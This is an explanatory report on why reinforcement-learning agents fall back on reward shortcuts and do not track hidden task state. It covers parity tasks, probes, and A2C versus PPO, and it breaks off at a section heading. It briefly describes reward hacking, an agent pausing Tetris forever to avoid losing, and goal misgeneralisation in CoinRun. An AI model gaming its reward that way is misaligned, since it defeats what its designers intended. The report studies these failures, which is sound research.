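# How optimiser choice, training budget and task structure affect whether reinforcement-learning agents escape reward shortcuts

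## What reward shortcuts and hidden task state are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical score. It does not always learn the task its designers intended, and sometimes settles on a simple rule that earns a fair part of the score in the situations that usually come up in training. Such a rule is a reward shortcut if it does not track the hidden task state but still earns more than random play would. The hidden task state is the fact about the task's progress that determines which action is best and that the program cannot see when it acts.

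The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment sends back a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what the agent has observed. In the experiments below, a neural network computes the policy. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counted a little less. At a typical discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 received 15 steps later counts as 0.86. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

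An agent's observation can omit information it needs to choose the right action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze have a door, and each may call for a different action. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced the same problem in video games, where a single screen does not show the whole situation, so they gave their network the last four frames at once. A fixed window still omits anything that happened before it. The usual alternative is a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from step to step and can in principle retain information from the first observation.

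### The parity task

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built a set of small tasks in which the experimenter knows the hidden state exactly at every step. In one of them, called parity, an episode is a stream of 0s and 1s. At each step, the agent picks the next symbol with some fixed probability (one half in most experiments), and otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current step is its own, and how much time remains. Its only reward comes at the end and is 1 if the stream contains an even number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

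The hidden task state is whether the count of 1s so far is even or odd. Formally, the task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Parity has two states. A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. Here is one episode of six steps.

| Step | Who picks | Symbol | 1s so far | Hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
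| 1 | environment | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | agent | 1 | 2 | even |
| 3 | environment | 1 | 3 | odd |
| 4 | environment | 0 | 3 | odd |
| 5 | environment | 0 | 3 | odd |
| 6 | agent | 1 | 4 | even, so reward 1 |

At step 6, the agent observes that the last symbol was 0, that it is its turn, and that this is the final step. The right choice is 1. If only step 3 changes, from 1 to 0, the observation at step 6 is the same, but the count is two and the right choice is 0. The agent cannot tell the two cases apart from the current observation, so it must have kept track of the running parity.

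Half the time, the agent takes the last step, and it is certain to succeed if it knows the parity. The other half of the time, the environment draws the last symbol, and the agent has a 50% chance of success. The best achievable success rate is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is two thirds of the best rate. This is the random-play baseline of 0.67 that Allchin reports for parity, on a scale where 1.0 is optimal play. Without this baseline, a reader might well take "67% of optimal" to mean that the agent had learned something.

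An agent that remembers the symbols it has seen can always work out the parity, because parity is a known function of those symbols. Many problems with partial observations are harder. Suppose the display showed each symbol wrongly one time in ten. After five symbols, even a perfect record of the display would give the right parity only about 66% of the time. The most the agent could maintain is what Murphy calls a belief state, a probability for each possible state, updated by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. In the parity task this belief is always certain, so an agent that fails does not lack information. Either its network cannot hold the count or training did not teach it to.

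### Reward shortcuts

Parity also offers a shortcut, at least in principle. Allchin points out that an agent can cancel a random symbol by playing the same symbol again later, since two equal symbols never change the parity. One such rule is "if the environment has just moved, repeat its symbol; otherwise play 0", which needs a memory of one step. It guarantees an even count when an agent's turn immediately follows every environment turn, which happens in 13 of the 64 possible orders of turns in a six-step episode. In the other 51 orders, at least one random symbol goes uncancelled, and the count is equally likely to be even or odd. The rule therefore succeeds about 60% of the time, which is 0.80 of the optimum and clearly better than random play. In the episode above, the rule plays 1 at step 2, as in the table, but at step 6 it repeats the 0 and loses. In 32-step episodes, it has almost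 no advantage over random play, because at least one random symbol nearly always goes uncancelled.

On other tasks, shortcuts earn much more reward. Allchin computed the exact maximum reward for policies with short memories on a seven-state counter, where the hidden state is the remainder when the binary number spelled out so far is divided by 7. Episodes had eight symbols, and the agent controlled each step with probability 0.8. Random play earns 0.18 of the optimal reward. A policy that uses only the last symbol can reach 0.71, and one that uses the last four can reach 0.96, so an agent could come within 4% of the optimum without tracking the remainder.

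The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which mostly concerns image and text classifiers. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position, because the training images always put stars in two of the corners and moons in the other two. When the positions changed, the network did no better than guessing. A reward shortcut differs slightly. It is a policy that does not track the hidden state, and it only has to beat random play, whereas the paper's shortcuts score well on ordinary test data.

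Some agents never get more reward than random actions would, which means they have not learned even a shortcut. An agent escapes when it moves from either a shortcut or random-level play to a policy that tracks the hidden task state.

Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which the designer specifies the wrong reward and the agent collects it in a way the designer did not want. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut learning" more broadly than this report does, and include reward hacking such as an algorithm that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In the parity task, the reward is exactly what the designer intends, and the copying rule earns less of it than a better policy would, without exploiting a loophole.

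Goal misgeneralisation is closer, since it too arises under a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran competently to the end, but generally ignored the coin. These agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked memory. The copying agent stops performing competently in a long parity episode, which looks more like what Langosco and colleagues call a failure of capability generalisation. The boundary is not settled, though, since Allchin describes a shortcut learned in place of the underlying state machine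 as a form of goal misgeneralisation. For hidden-state tasks it seems more useful to ask whether the agent tracks the state, because that question has a definite answer.

### Three training algorithms

Three algorithms recur in the evidence on whether agents escape reward shortcuts. The first, A2C (advantage actor-critic), trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that predicts the return. It makes an action more likely when the return exceeds the critic's prediction and less likely when the return falls short. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method in a version where many copies of the agent update the network at different times. In A2C, the copies update it together.

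*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which also raises and lowers the probabilities of actions in this way. PPO goes over each batch of data several times to learn more from it, whereas A2C makes a single gradient update per batch (*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2023). To keep the repeated updates from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to push an action's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, typically 20% up or down.

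DQN (deep Q-network) uses a network to estimate the return from each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves, so there is no separate policy network. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, and the network learns from random samples of that buffer. In the Atari experiments of Mnih and colleagues, the buffer held the latest million frames.

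A2C and PPO are on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy has gathered. PPO fits this definition only approximately, because it makes more than one pass over each batch and the policy has changed slightly by the second, but it soon discards the batch. DQN is off-policy because its buffer mixes steps from many older versions of the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes off-policy methods as decoupling data generation from the current policy. By contrast, an on-policy agent's current behaviour determines what data it learns from next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best current action is to move left, so samples from the left-hand side dominate its training.

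Allchin treats the choice between A2C and PPO as a choice of optimiser. "Optimiser" here means the whole learning algorithm, not the gradient rule inside it, such as Adam, which turns each computed gradient into a change to the network's weights.

### Never learning the state, and dropping it

An agent can finish training without the hidden state because it never learned it. The clearest example is A2C on parity, which Allchin found reached 0.66 of the optimum, against 0.67 for random play. Allchin also used a state probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the true state from the network's internal activations. The probe did barely better than always guessing the most common state. A2C showed no sign of even the modest gain that the copying rule provides.

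An agent can also learn to use the state and later stop. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, showed this in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals at the far end will give a reward. The signal then disappears, so the agent at first has to remember it. But once the agent always takes one route after green and another after purple, its position reveals the colour, and remembering the signal no longer improves its reward. They trained agents with PPO and tested them at intervals in a copy of the maze with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one route onto the other. Performance on the ice rose early in training and then fell as the agents committed to their routes. For a while, then, the agents could still find the right goal after being pushed off course, which distinguishes this from never learning to use the state. Suau and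 colleagues named the cause policy confounding, a false correlation between observations and reward that the agent's own behaviour creates. *Breaking Habits* (2025) calls the resulting shortcuts habits, which work only along the paths the agent typically follows.

Training reward can reveal only one of the two failures. The A2C agent on parity earns less than the best possible reward, which is noticeable if someone has worked out what that maximum is. The agent in the maze earns full reward as long as it stays on its usual routes, so its training curve doesn't show that it has stopped using the signal.

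## How to tell whether an agent has learned the state

Allchin's tasks are small enough that the experimenter can calculate the best possible reward exactly and compare any reward curve with it. The experimenter also knows the hidden state, and can check whether the network's activations contain it. These two measurements can disagree, because an agent can earn a fair reward without learning the state, and can still play badly after learning it.

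### The best achievable reward

δ(q, a) is the state that follows state q when the next symbol is a, and p is the probability that the agent, rather than the environment, picks the symbol. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends in one of the automaton's accepting states, such as "even" in parity. The environment's random symbols are essential because, on most tasks, an agent that chose every symbol could memorise one winning string and play it every time without tracking the state.

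Let V(q, r) be the highest achievable chance of success from state q with r steps left. With no steps left, V(q, 0) is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. With more steps left,

V(q, r) = p × [largest V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over all symbols a] + (1 − p) × [average V(δ(q, a), r − 1) over all symbols a].

The first term covers the agent's turns, when it can pick the symbol that leads to the best next state. The second covers the environment's turns. Each value depends only on values with one fewer step remaining, so the calculation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards, a method called backward induction.

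In parity with p = 0.5, both states are worth 0.75 with one step left, by the calculation given earlier. With two steps left, both symbols lead to a state worth 0.75, so the value is again 0.75, and it remains so however long the episode is.

The task mod_3 is less trivial. It works like the seven-state counter, with 3 in place of 7. Each new symbol doubles the binary number spelled out so far and adds 0 or 1, and the agent succeeds if the final remainder is 0.

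| Steps left | Parity: even | Parity: odd | mod_3: remainder 0 | mod_3: remainder 1 | mod_3: remainder 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

An agent at remainder 2 with one step left has already lost, because doubling 2 and adding 0 or 1 gives 4 or 5, and neither is divisible by 3. So at remainder 1 with two steps left, it should play 1, which leads to remainder 0, rather than 0, which leads to remainder 2. Over long episodes, the best success rate on mod_3 settles at about 0.69.

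Normalised reward is the agent's success rate divided by V at the start of the episode. Random play succeeds about a third of the time on mod_3, which gives a baseline normalised reward of 0.48, compared with 0.67 on parity. A normalised reward of 0.70 would therefore be well above random play on mod_3 but barely above it on parity.

The same calculation identifies tasks that aren't worth studying. One candidate task only required the stream to contain 0010 somewhere, and random play already reached the optimum. The calculation also helps interpret tests on longer episodes. Allchin trained agents on streams of 4 to 32 symbols and tested them on streams of 65 to 128. Because the optimum on parity and the counters hardly changes with length, an agent whose score falls on the long streams has lost track of the state.

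### What a high reward rules out

A high enough reward can rule out some shortcuts without anyone inspecting the network. Allchin defines a finite-memory ceiling, V_m, as the highest reward a policy can earn if it sees only the last m symbols of the stream. An agent that keeps earning more than V_m therefore cannot be following such a policy.

In two-step parity, a policy with m = 0 sees no earlier symbols and can do no better than always play 0. The first symbol is then 0 with probability 0.75, because the agent chooses it half the time and it is otherwise drawn at random. If the agent has the second turn, it plays 0 and succeeds with probability 0.75. If the environment has the second turn, the probability is 0.5. These cases are equally likely, so the policy succeeds with probability 0.625, or 0.83 of the optimum. An agent that reliably beats this must be responding to the first symbol.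 A policy with m = 1 can see everything that matters in a two-step episode, so its ceiling equals the optimum and no score could rule it out.

Beating the ceiling for one memory length therefore rules out policies limited to that length, but not policies with longer memory. On the seven-state counter described earlier, an agent at 0.90 of the optimum would beat every policy that uses only the last symbol, but it could still be relying on the last four. Measured rewards are also averages over a limited number of episodes, so a single result just above the ceiling is weak evidence. A reward below the ceiling is inconclusive, because an agent can track the state and still act badly.

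Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a more general result of this kind. Suppose an agent is in one of two environments and isn't told which. In both, good play leads to a situation that looks the same but calls for a different action in each. Suppose also that a near-optimal agent reaches that situation with probability at least ρ, and that a wrong action there reduces the return by at least g. Leaving discounting aside, if the agent's return is within ρg/2 of the optimum in both environments, its memory contents must differ between them, at least on average over many episodes.

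The last step of parity shows where the threshold comes from if "even" and "odd" are the two environments. The agent gets the last turn half the time, so ρ is 0.5. The right symbol is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so g is 1 and the threshold is 0.25. The optimum is 0.75, and subtracting the threshold leaves 0.5, so an agent that succeeds more than half the time in both cases must remember something that separates them. An agent with the same memory in both would play 0 equally often in both, so it would lose as much when the count was odd as it gained when the count was even.

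The theorem requires good performance in both environments, and an agent can have a high average while performing badly in one that is rare. The theorem also applies only where situations that look alike need different actions. In the maze studied by Suau and colleagues, the agents followed fixed routes, so situations that looked alike no longer needed different actions.

### Looking for the state inside the network

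To find out what information a network holds, Allchin records its activations just before the policy's output layer while the agent plays, and trains a state probe on them. The probe is linear, meaning it scores each possible state by a weighted sum of the activations and picks the one with the highest score. Allchin trains the probe on some episodes and tests it on others, because neighbouring steps of one episode are so similar that a probe trained on one could get the next right too easily.

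The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. Its maximum is about 0.48 on parity, where a guess is right about half the time, and about 0.60 on mod_3, so a gap of 0.3 is closer to the maximum on parity than on mod_3. Allchin also trains the probe on arbitrary labels. If it could fit those just as well, its success with the true state would reflect the probe's ability to fit labels more than what the network has learned.

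A low probe gap might mean that this type of network can't hold the state. The supervised capacity test checks this by training the same network on streams of random play labelled with the correct state. A GRU (gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent network) learned the counting tasks perfectly and stayed perfect on streams four times as long as those in training. A network that saw only a fixed window of recent symbols fell to chance on the long streams, as did a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), which had an accuracy of 0.55 on parity. So when a GRU trained on reward fails to track parity, the cause isn't a lack of capacity. The test doesn't show that a single reward at the end of each episode is enough to learn the solution, because the labels give far more guidance.

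Even a perfect probe shows only that the state can be read from the activations, so Allchin uses a third test to see whether the policy relies on it. Allchin shifts the activations along the direction that the probe associates with a different state, and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to match. On the last step of parity, a shift from "even" to "odd" should change the choice from 0 to 1. For comparison, Allchin also shifts the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

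Allchin reports this test on seven policies that had learned the state because they were also trained to predict it. The edits produced the expected action 32% to 68% of the time, compared with 0% to 21% for edits in random directions. These policies evidently used the state, though many of the edits failed. The result may not hold for agents that learned from reward alone.

### Perception gaps and planning gaps

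These tests distinguish two causes of poor performance. In a perception gap, the network could represent the state, but the probe can't decode it from the trained agent, so the agent needs help learning the state. In a planning gap, the probe can decode the state, but the agent still acts far from optimally, so it needs help acting well.

Allchin's example of a perception gap is mined_ean, a 20-state automaton recovered from the check-digit rule for product barcodes. The agent's probe gap was 0.03, close to zero, and its reward fell 0.82 short of the optimum. In the capacity test, the network needed 104,000 labelled samples, ten times the usual number, to reach perfect accuracy. A test with fewer samples could have wrongly suggested that the network could not hold the state.

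The example of a planning gap is the task ends_with_1000, where the stream has to end in 1000. The probe gap was 0.62, but normalised reward was only 0.41. Allchin says the agent represents the state but cannot act on it.

The best policy on ends_with_1000 is to play 1 with four steps left and 0 on each of the last three steps, whatever came before. The agent can see how many steps are left, so it could reach the optimum without knowing the state, but it had not learned the timing. The state in this task depends only on the last four symbols, which a recurrent network might well retain anyway. A high probe reading is therefore less impressive here than on parity, where no fixed number of recent symbols is enough to determine the state.

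Allchin argues that reward can't distinguish the two kinds of gap. Across the tasks, the probe gap had a rank correlation of −0.29 with the shortfall in reward and −0.25 with the drop in reward on longer streams. (Zero means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one.) These correlations are weak, but with only 15 tasks, a measured −0.29 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3.

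The individual tasks are better evidence. The agent fell at least 0.25 short of the optimum on nine of them, and the probe gap across those nine ranged from 0.03 on mined_ean to 0.65 on a similar task, ends_with_101.

Comparing the agents with random play reveals part of the difference between them. On mined_ean, random digits pass the check one time in ten and optimal play succeeds 55% of the time, so random play scores 0.18 as a fraction of optimal, the same as the agent. On ends_with_1000, random play succeeds one time in 16 and optimal play about 32% of the time, so the baseline is 0.20, and the agent scored twice that. These baselines show that the ends_with_1000 agent learned something and the mined_ean agent apparently learned nothing, but they don't show what information either network held.

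### Where probes mislead

A probe may be able to read information from a model's activations even if that information has no effect on the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but those activations did not influence the model's answer. In the middle layers, the activations did influence the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them.

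One response is amnesic probing, which deletes the information a probe has found and measures whether performance suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in this work, how well a probe could read information did not necessarily show how much the task depended on it. It adds that such an intervention should remove all of the target information and nothing else. The same standard applies to Allchin's edits. A failed edit may have changed the state only partly, and a successful one may have disturbed something else, though the comparison with random directions makes that less likely.

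A low probe score can also mislead, because a linear probe's failure shows only that the information can't be recovered well in linear form (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs, the type of network Allchin uses, to memorise up to nine symbols and repeat them. Networks with 64 hidden units repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, yet neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear one could decode the sequence from the final activations.

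These networks stored a symbol in the same direction wherever it came in the sequence, and used magnitude to mark its position. The largest component had to be read and subtracted before the next became readable. Edits that Csordás and colleagues designed around this scheme replaced a chosen symbol with 87% accuracy, compared with 1% for edits that assumed the networks stored symbol pairs linearly.

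Allchin repeated the state probe with a small nonlinear network, and mined_ean stayed at chance. Given the GRU result, this isn't conclusive. But storage by magnitude suits a sequence that the network reads back in order, and Csordás and colleagues note that it can't serve as a general memory. An agent steering an automaton may need the current state at any step, so it seems unlikely to store the state this way.

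The agent's behaviour can also inflate the probe's score, because by default the probe learns from the situations the agent brings about. If the agent keeps the automaton mostly in a few states, or makes the state easy to guess from the last symbol, the probe can score well even though the network tracks very little. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the most common state corrects for only part of this.

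Allchin therefore froze the trained networks and probed them again on streams of random play. On mod_5, the five-state counter, the share of the achievable probe gap fell from 0.48 to 0.26, so the agent's habits had accounted for nearly half of the apparent knowledge. The contrast between the two gaps remained, with the probe still at chance on mined_ean and still able to read the states fully in the planning-gap tasks.

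### Altering the environment

All the probe-based tests require the experimenter to know the true state, and experimenters rarely do outside purpose-built tasks. The alternative is to change the environment and see whether the agent still performs well.

For example, in the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the built-in opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested that agents trained against such an opponent use its paddle as an extra clue to where the ball is.

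In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions a person can read as a decision tree. They noticed that the Pong agent's tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it went on playing. Ordinary deep agents trained with PPO fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents dropped similarly. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that matter most to a decision, had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they should for an agent playing properly. When the researchers removed the opponent from the inputs of their readable agents, these agents learned to play both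 versions of the game, so the shortcut was not necessary.

A drop in score after a change is ambiguous, because the change may have made the game harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* by using changes that should make games easier, or at least no harder, and by also testing people on them. In their "lazy enemy" version of Pong, they overwrite the opponent's position in the game's memory so that the opponent stands still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. The opponent's paddle then no longer shows where the approaching ball is, but the ball is as visible as before.

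| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (a distributed actor-critic algorithm) | 9 | 6 |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Scores run from −21 to 21. After the change, DQN and PPO went from winning almost every point to losing most of them, while the score of IMPALA, which was weaker to begin with, dropped only slightly. The human participants were beginners with 10 to 15 minutes of practice. The uncertainty ranges around their two scores overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the change did not hurt them than that it helped.

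Pong illustrates a danger for probes, although its ball is visible on the screen, not hidden like the state in parity. A probe for the ball's height, trained on ordinary games, would score well on a network that represented only the opponent's paddle, because the two heights are almost equal. Breaking the correlation shows which of the two the network represents, much as probing on random play does in Allchin's tasks.

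But the altered game shows only that the agents' play depended on how the opponent moved. An agent would fail in the same way whether it never represented the ball's height or represented it but ignored it. Researchers also have to suspect the right cue before they can design the alteration, and in Pong, identifying that cue required a decision tree simple enough for a person to read.

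## How the policy update affects escape

A GRU can hold the running count in parity, but it did not learn to do so when Allchin trained it with A2C. Allchin had more success training the same network with PPO. The two algorithms differ in how they use the rewards from a batch of episodes to change the network's weights.

### The A2C update

Take an agent that makes a single choice. Its expected reward is the sum of π(a) × r(a) over all actions, where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a and r(a) is the reward that follows. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights so that this sum rises fastest. Because ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a), the gradient is

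Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a).

This is an average over the actions the agent takes, so the agent can estimate it from experience without knowing what the other actions would have earned. The factor ∇log π(a) is the score function, so the method is called the score-function gradient.

For whole episodes, A2C adds up one such term for each of the agent's turns and averages over the batch:

g = average of Σ A_t × ∇log π(a_t | h_t), with A_t = G_t − b(h_t).

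Here h_t is what the agent has observed up to step t, G_t is the return from that step, and the value baseline, b(h_t), is the critic's prediction of that return. The advantage, A_t, is G_t − b(h_t). Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) is zero. But it changes the effect of any single batch.

Suppose an agent plays 1 on the last step of parity and the critic predicts a return of 0.5. If the count is even, the advantage is 0.5 and the update makes 1 more likely, while if the count is odd, the advantage is −0.5 and the update makes 1 less likely. Without the baseline, the update after a success would be twice as large, and a failure would produce no update. If the network responds identically in both cases, the updates cancel on average. To do better, training has to enlarge some difference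 between the network's activations for even and odd counts.

Allchin's tasks give a reward only at the end, so G_t depends on how that reward is credited to earlier actions. Broadcast credit assigns the full reward to every action. Discounted credit multiplies the reward by 0.99 for each step between the action and the end, so the first action of a 32-step episode gets 0.73 of the reward.

### What PPO changes

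PPO uses the same score function but computes the advantage differently. Allchin's version uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes the actual outcome with the critic's later predictions. It starts from the critic's error over one step,

e_t = r_t + γ × b(h_{t+1}) − b(h_t),

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount. The error is positive when the step leaves the agent better off than the critic expected. The advantage is a weighted sum of this error and all later ones:

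A_t = e_t + γλ × e_{t+1} + (γλ)² × e_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the result is the discounted return minus the baseline, as in A2C. With λ = 0, only the one-step error remains. Allchin's standard settings are λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99.

When an agent plays parity at random, its chance of success stays at one half until the last symbol, so an accurate critic makes no error before then. The first action of a 32-step episode then receives the final error with a weight of only 0.15. This low weight could well help, because early actions have no effect on the outcome under random play, and giving them more weight, as A2C does, only adds noise.

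Allchin's PPO also normalises the advantages. It subtracts their mean over the batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that the updates have a similar scale whether rewards are common or rare.

The clipped ratio, which limits how far an update can move the policy, compares the new policy with the one that gathered the data:

w_t = π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t).

PPO then adjusts the weights to increase the average of

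min( w_t × A_t, clip(w_t, 0.8, 1.2) × A_t ),

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and its advantage is positive, there is nothing to gain from raising the probability past 0.6. If the advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from lowering it below 0.4. Before the weights have moved, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the same as A2C's would be for the same advantages. Clipping therefore matters only because PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. Allchin's version made four passes.

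### The two-by-two experiment

Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations for A2C's failure. The optimiser hypothesis was that A2C was too weak, so a stronger algorithm would raise the reward and the probe gap together. The reward-channel hypothesis was that A2C failed because it received a single reward at the end of each episode, so changing the credit scheme would move the probe gap even with the same optimiser.

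The experiment tested A2C and PPO, each with broadcast and discounted credit, on parity and mod_3. Allchin decided in advance that a substantially higher probe gap under PPO, with the credit scheme held fixed, would support the optimiser hypothesis, and that a substantially higher gap under discounted credit, with the optimiser held fixed, would support the credit hypothesis. The agent controlled half the steps on average, and each condition was run with five random seeds. The results for the GRU are below, with 95% confidence intervals.

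| Optimiser and credit | Parity: normalised reward | Parity: probe gap | mod_3: normalised reward | mod_3: probe gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C, broadcast | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.18 | 0.15 ± 0.12 |
| PPO, broadcast | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
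| Random play | 0.67 | | 0.48 | |

On parity, A2C earned the same reward as random play under both credit schemes, and the probe detected almost nothing. Switching to PPO raised the probe gap by 0.12 with broadcast credit and 0.18 with discounted credit. Switching from broadcast to discounted credit raised it by only 0.01 under A2C and 0.07 under PPO. Allchin concluded that the results supported the optimiser hypothesis, and dropped an earlier interpretation that reinforcement learning from sparse rewards could not teach the hidden state at all.

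PPO only partly succeeded on parity. Its rewards of 0.79 and 0.80 are well short of the optimum, and the interval around 0.79 includes random play. An average of 0.80 could come from two seeds that played perfectly and three at random level, or from five that each learned something, but the wide intervals suggest that the seeds differed a lot. For comparison, networks that were also trained to predict the true state reached a probe gap of 0.28 on parity and 0.36 on mod_3. PPO with broadcast credit nearly matched the mod_3 figure, but neither version of PPO came close to the parity figure.

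On mod_3, discounting credit raised A2C's probe gap by 0.13 and lowered PPO's by the same amount, so the effects cancel when averaged over the two optimisers. PPO's lead over A2C was 0.32 with broadcast credit but only 0.06 with discounted credit, which is small relative to the uncertainty. The optimiser mattered more than the credit scheme on parity, but on mod_3 its effect depended on the credit scheme. With five seeds per cell, even the direction of the credit effect on mod_3 could change in a larger experiment.

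The decision rule doesn't give a threshold for "substantially", so A2C's improvement on mod_3 could count as some support for the reward-channel hypothesis. The test of that hypothesis was also weak, because both credit schemes use the same single reward at the end and discounting changes its weight by at most about a quarter. A small effect from discounting therefore doesn't show that sparse reward is harmless. When Allchin added a reward at every step, the probe gap on parity rose to 0.30, more than either version of PPO reached here.

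PPO's benefit also depended on the network. On mod_3 streams of 65 to 128 symbols, the GRU trained with PPO had a normalised reward of 0.75 ± 0.20. A fixed-window network reached 0.55 and a transformer 0.49, about the same as random play.

### What the comparison did not isolate

In this experiment, "PPO" means the combination of GAE, advantage normalisation, clipping and repeated passes. PPO outperformed A2C, but Allchin did not test these parts separately, so the results don't show which part was responsible.

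The simplest alternative explanation is that PPO took more gradient steps. Both algorithms had 6,000 updates of 32 episodes. PPO made four passes over each batch, so it took at least 24,000 gradient steps. Allchin gives no figure for A2C, but it usually takes one step per batch, which would make 6,000. A separate A2C run, five times as long, partly tests this explanation. At one step per batch, it would have taken 30,000 gradient steps. It caught up with PPO on mod_3 but stayed at random level on parity.

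More gradient steps could therefore explain PPO's lead on mod_3, although the longer run also had five times the data. They are a less convincing explanation on parity, but the check there is imperfect because PPO's count of 24,000 steps assumes that its minibatch size of 64 refers to episodes, so that each batch of 32 fits in one minibatch. If it refers to time steps, PPO split each batch and took several times as many gradient steps.

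The amount of data per update also seems to matter. In Allchin's other PPO experiments, which used 64 episodes per update instead of 32, PPO reached a probe gap of 0.36 on mod_3, compared with 0.21 for discounted PPO in the table. This difference of 0.15 is larger than the 0.06 between A2C and PPO under discounted credit. Since the number of updates was the same, the larger batches also doubled the total number of episodes, and either change could have caused the improvement.

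*Breaking Habits* isolates one part of PPO, advantage normalisation, though it studies whether agents keep using information once they have learned a route. In its Key2Door task, an agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It can see its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so once it has learned to fetch the key and go straight to the door, it can infer from being at the door that it has the key. When started at the door without the key, PPO agents trained with advantage normalisation did poorly, and those trained without it did well.

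This shows that a component of the stronger optimiser can make an agent more likely to ignore a fact that matters. An algorithm that is better at escaping random-level play could be worse at continuing to use the state afterwards. Normalisation may not have hurt Allchin's agents, though, because the key in Key2Door is visible, so the task needs no memory, and the agents have no trouble earning reward in training.

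*Breaking Habits* also varied the batch size for PPO agents trained without a value baseline. Larger batches helped in Key2Door and another task, Diversion, but had little effect in the icy maze, where the agent must remember a signal. The gain from larger batches may therefore not carry over to memory tasks in general, and Allchin's result on mod_3 needs a direct test.

Allchin's trials with Qwen2.5, a family of language models, suggest another limit. The weaker optimiser was a form of REINFORCE, which uses the score-function gradient without a critic. On a task that required a log-in, a fetch and a submission in order, PPO raised the reward and REINFORCE did not. On the five-state counter mod_5, with episodes of eight symbols, neither optimiser worked. REINFORCE drifted below random play. PPO started at around 0.5 of the optimum and, after 300 updates on each of three seeds, finished at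 0.53, 0.53 and 0.27. The probe could read the state about as well after training as before, so PPO had neither taught the model the state nor erased it. The GRU agents received twenty times as many updates, so a longer run might have gone differently.

### Committal behaviour

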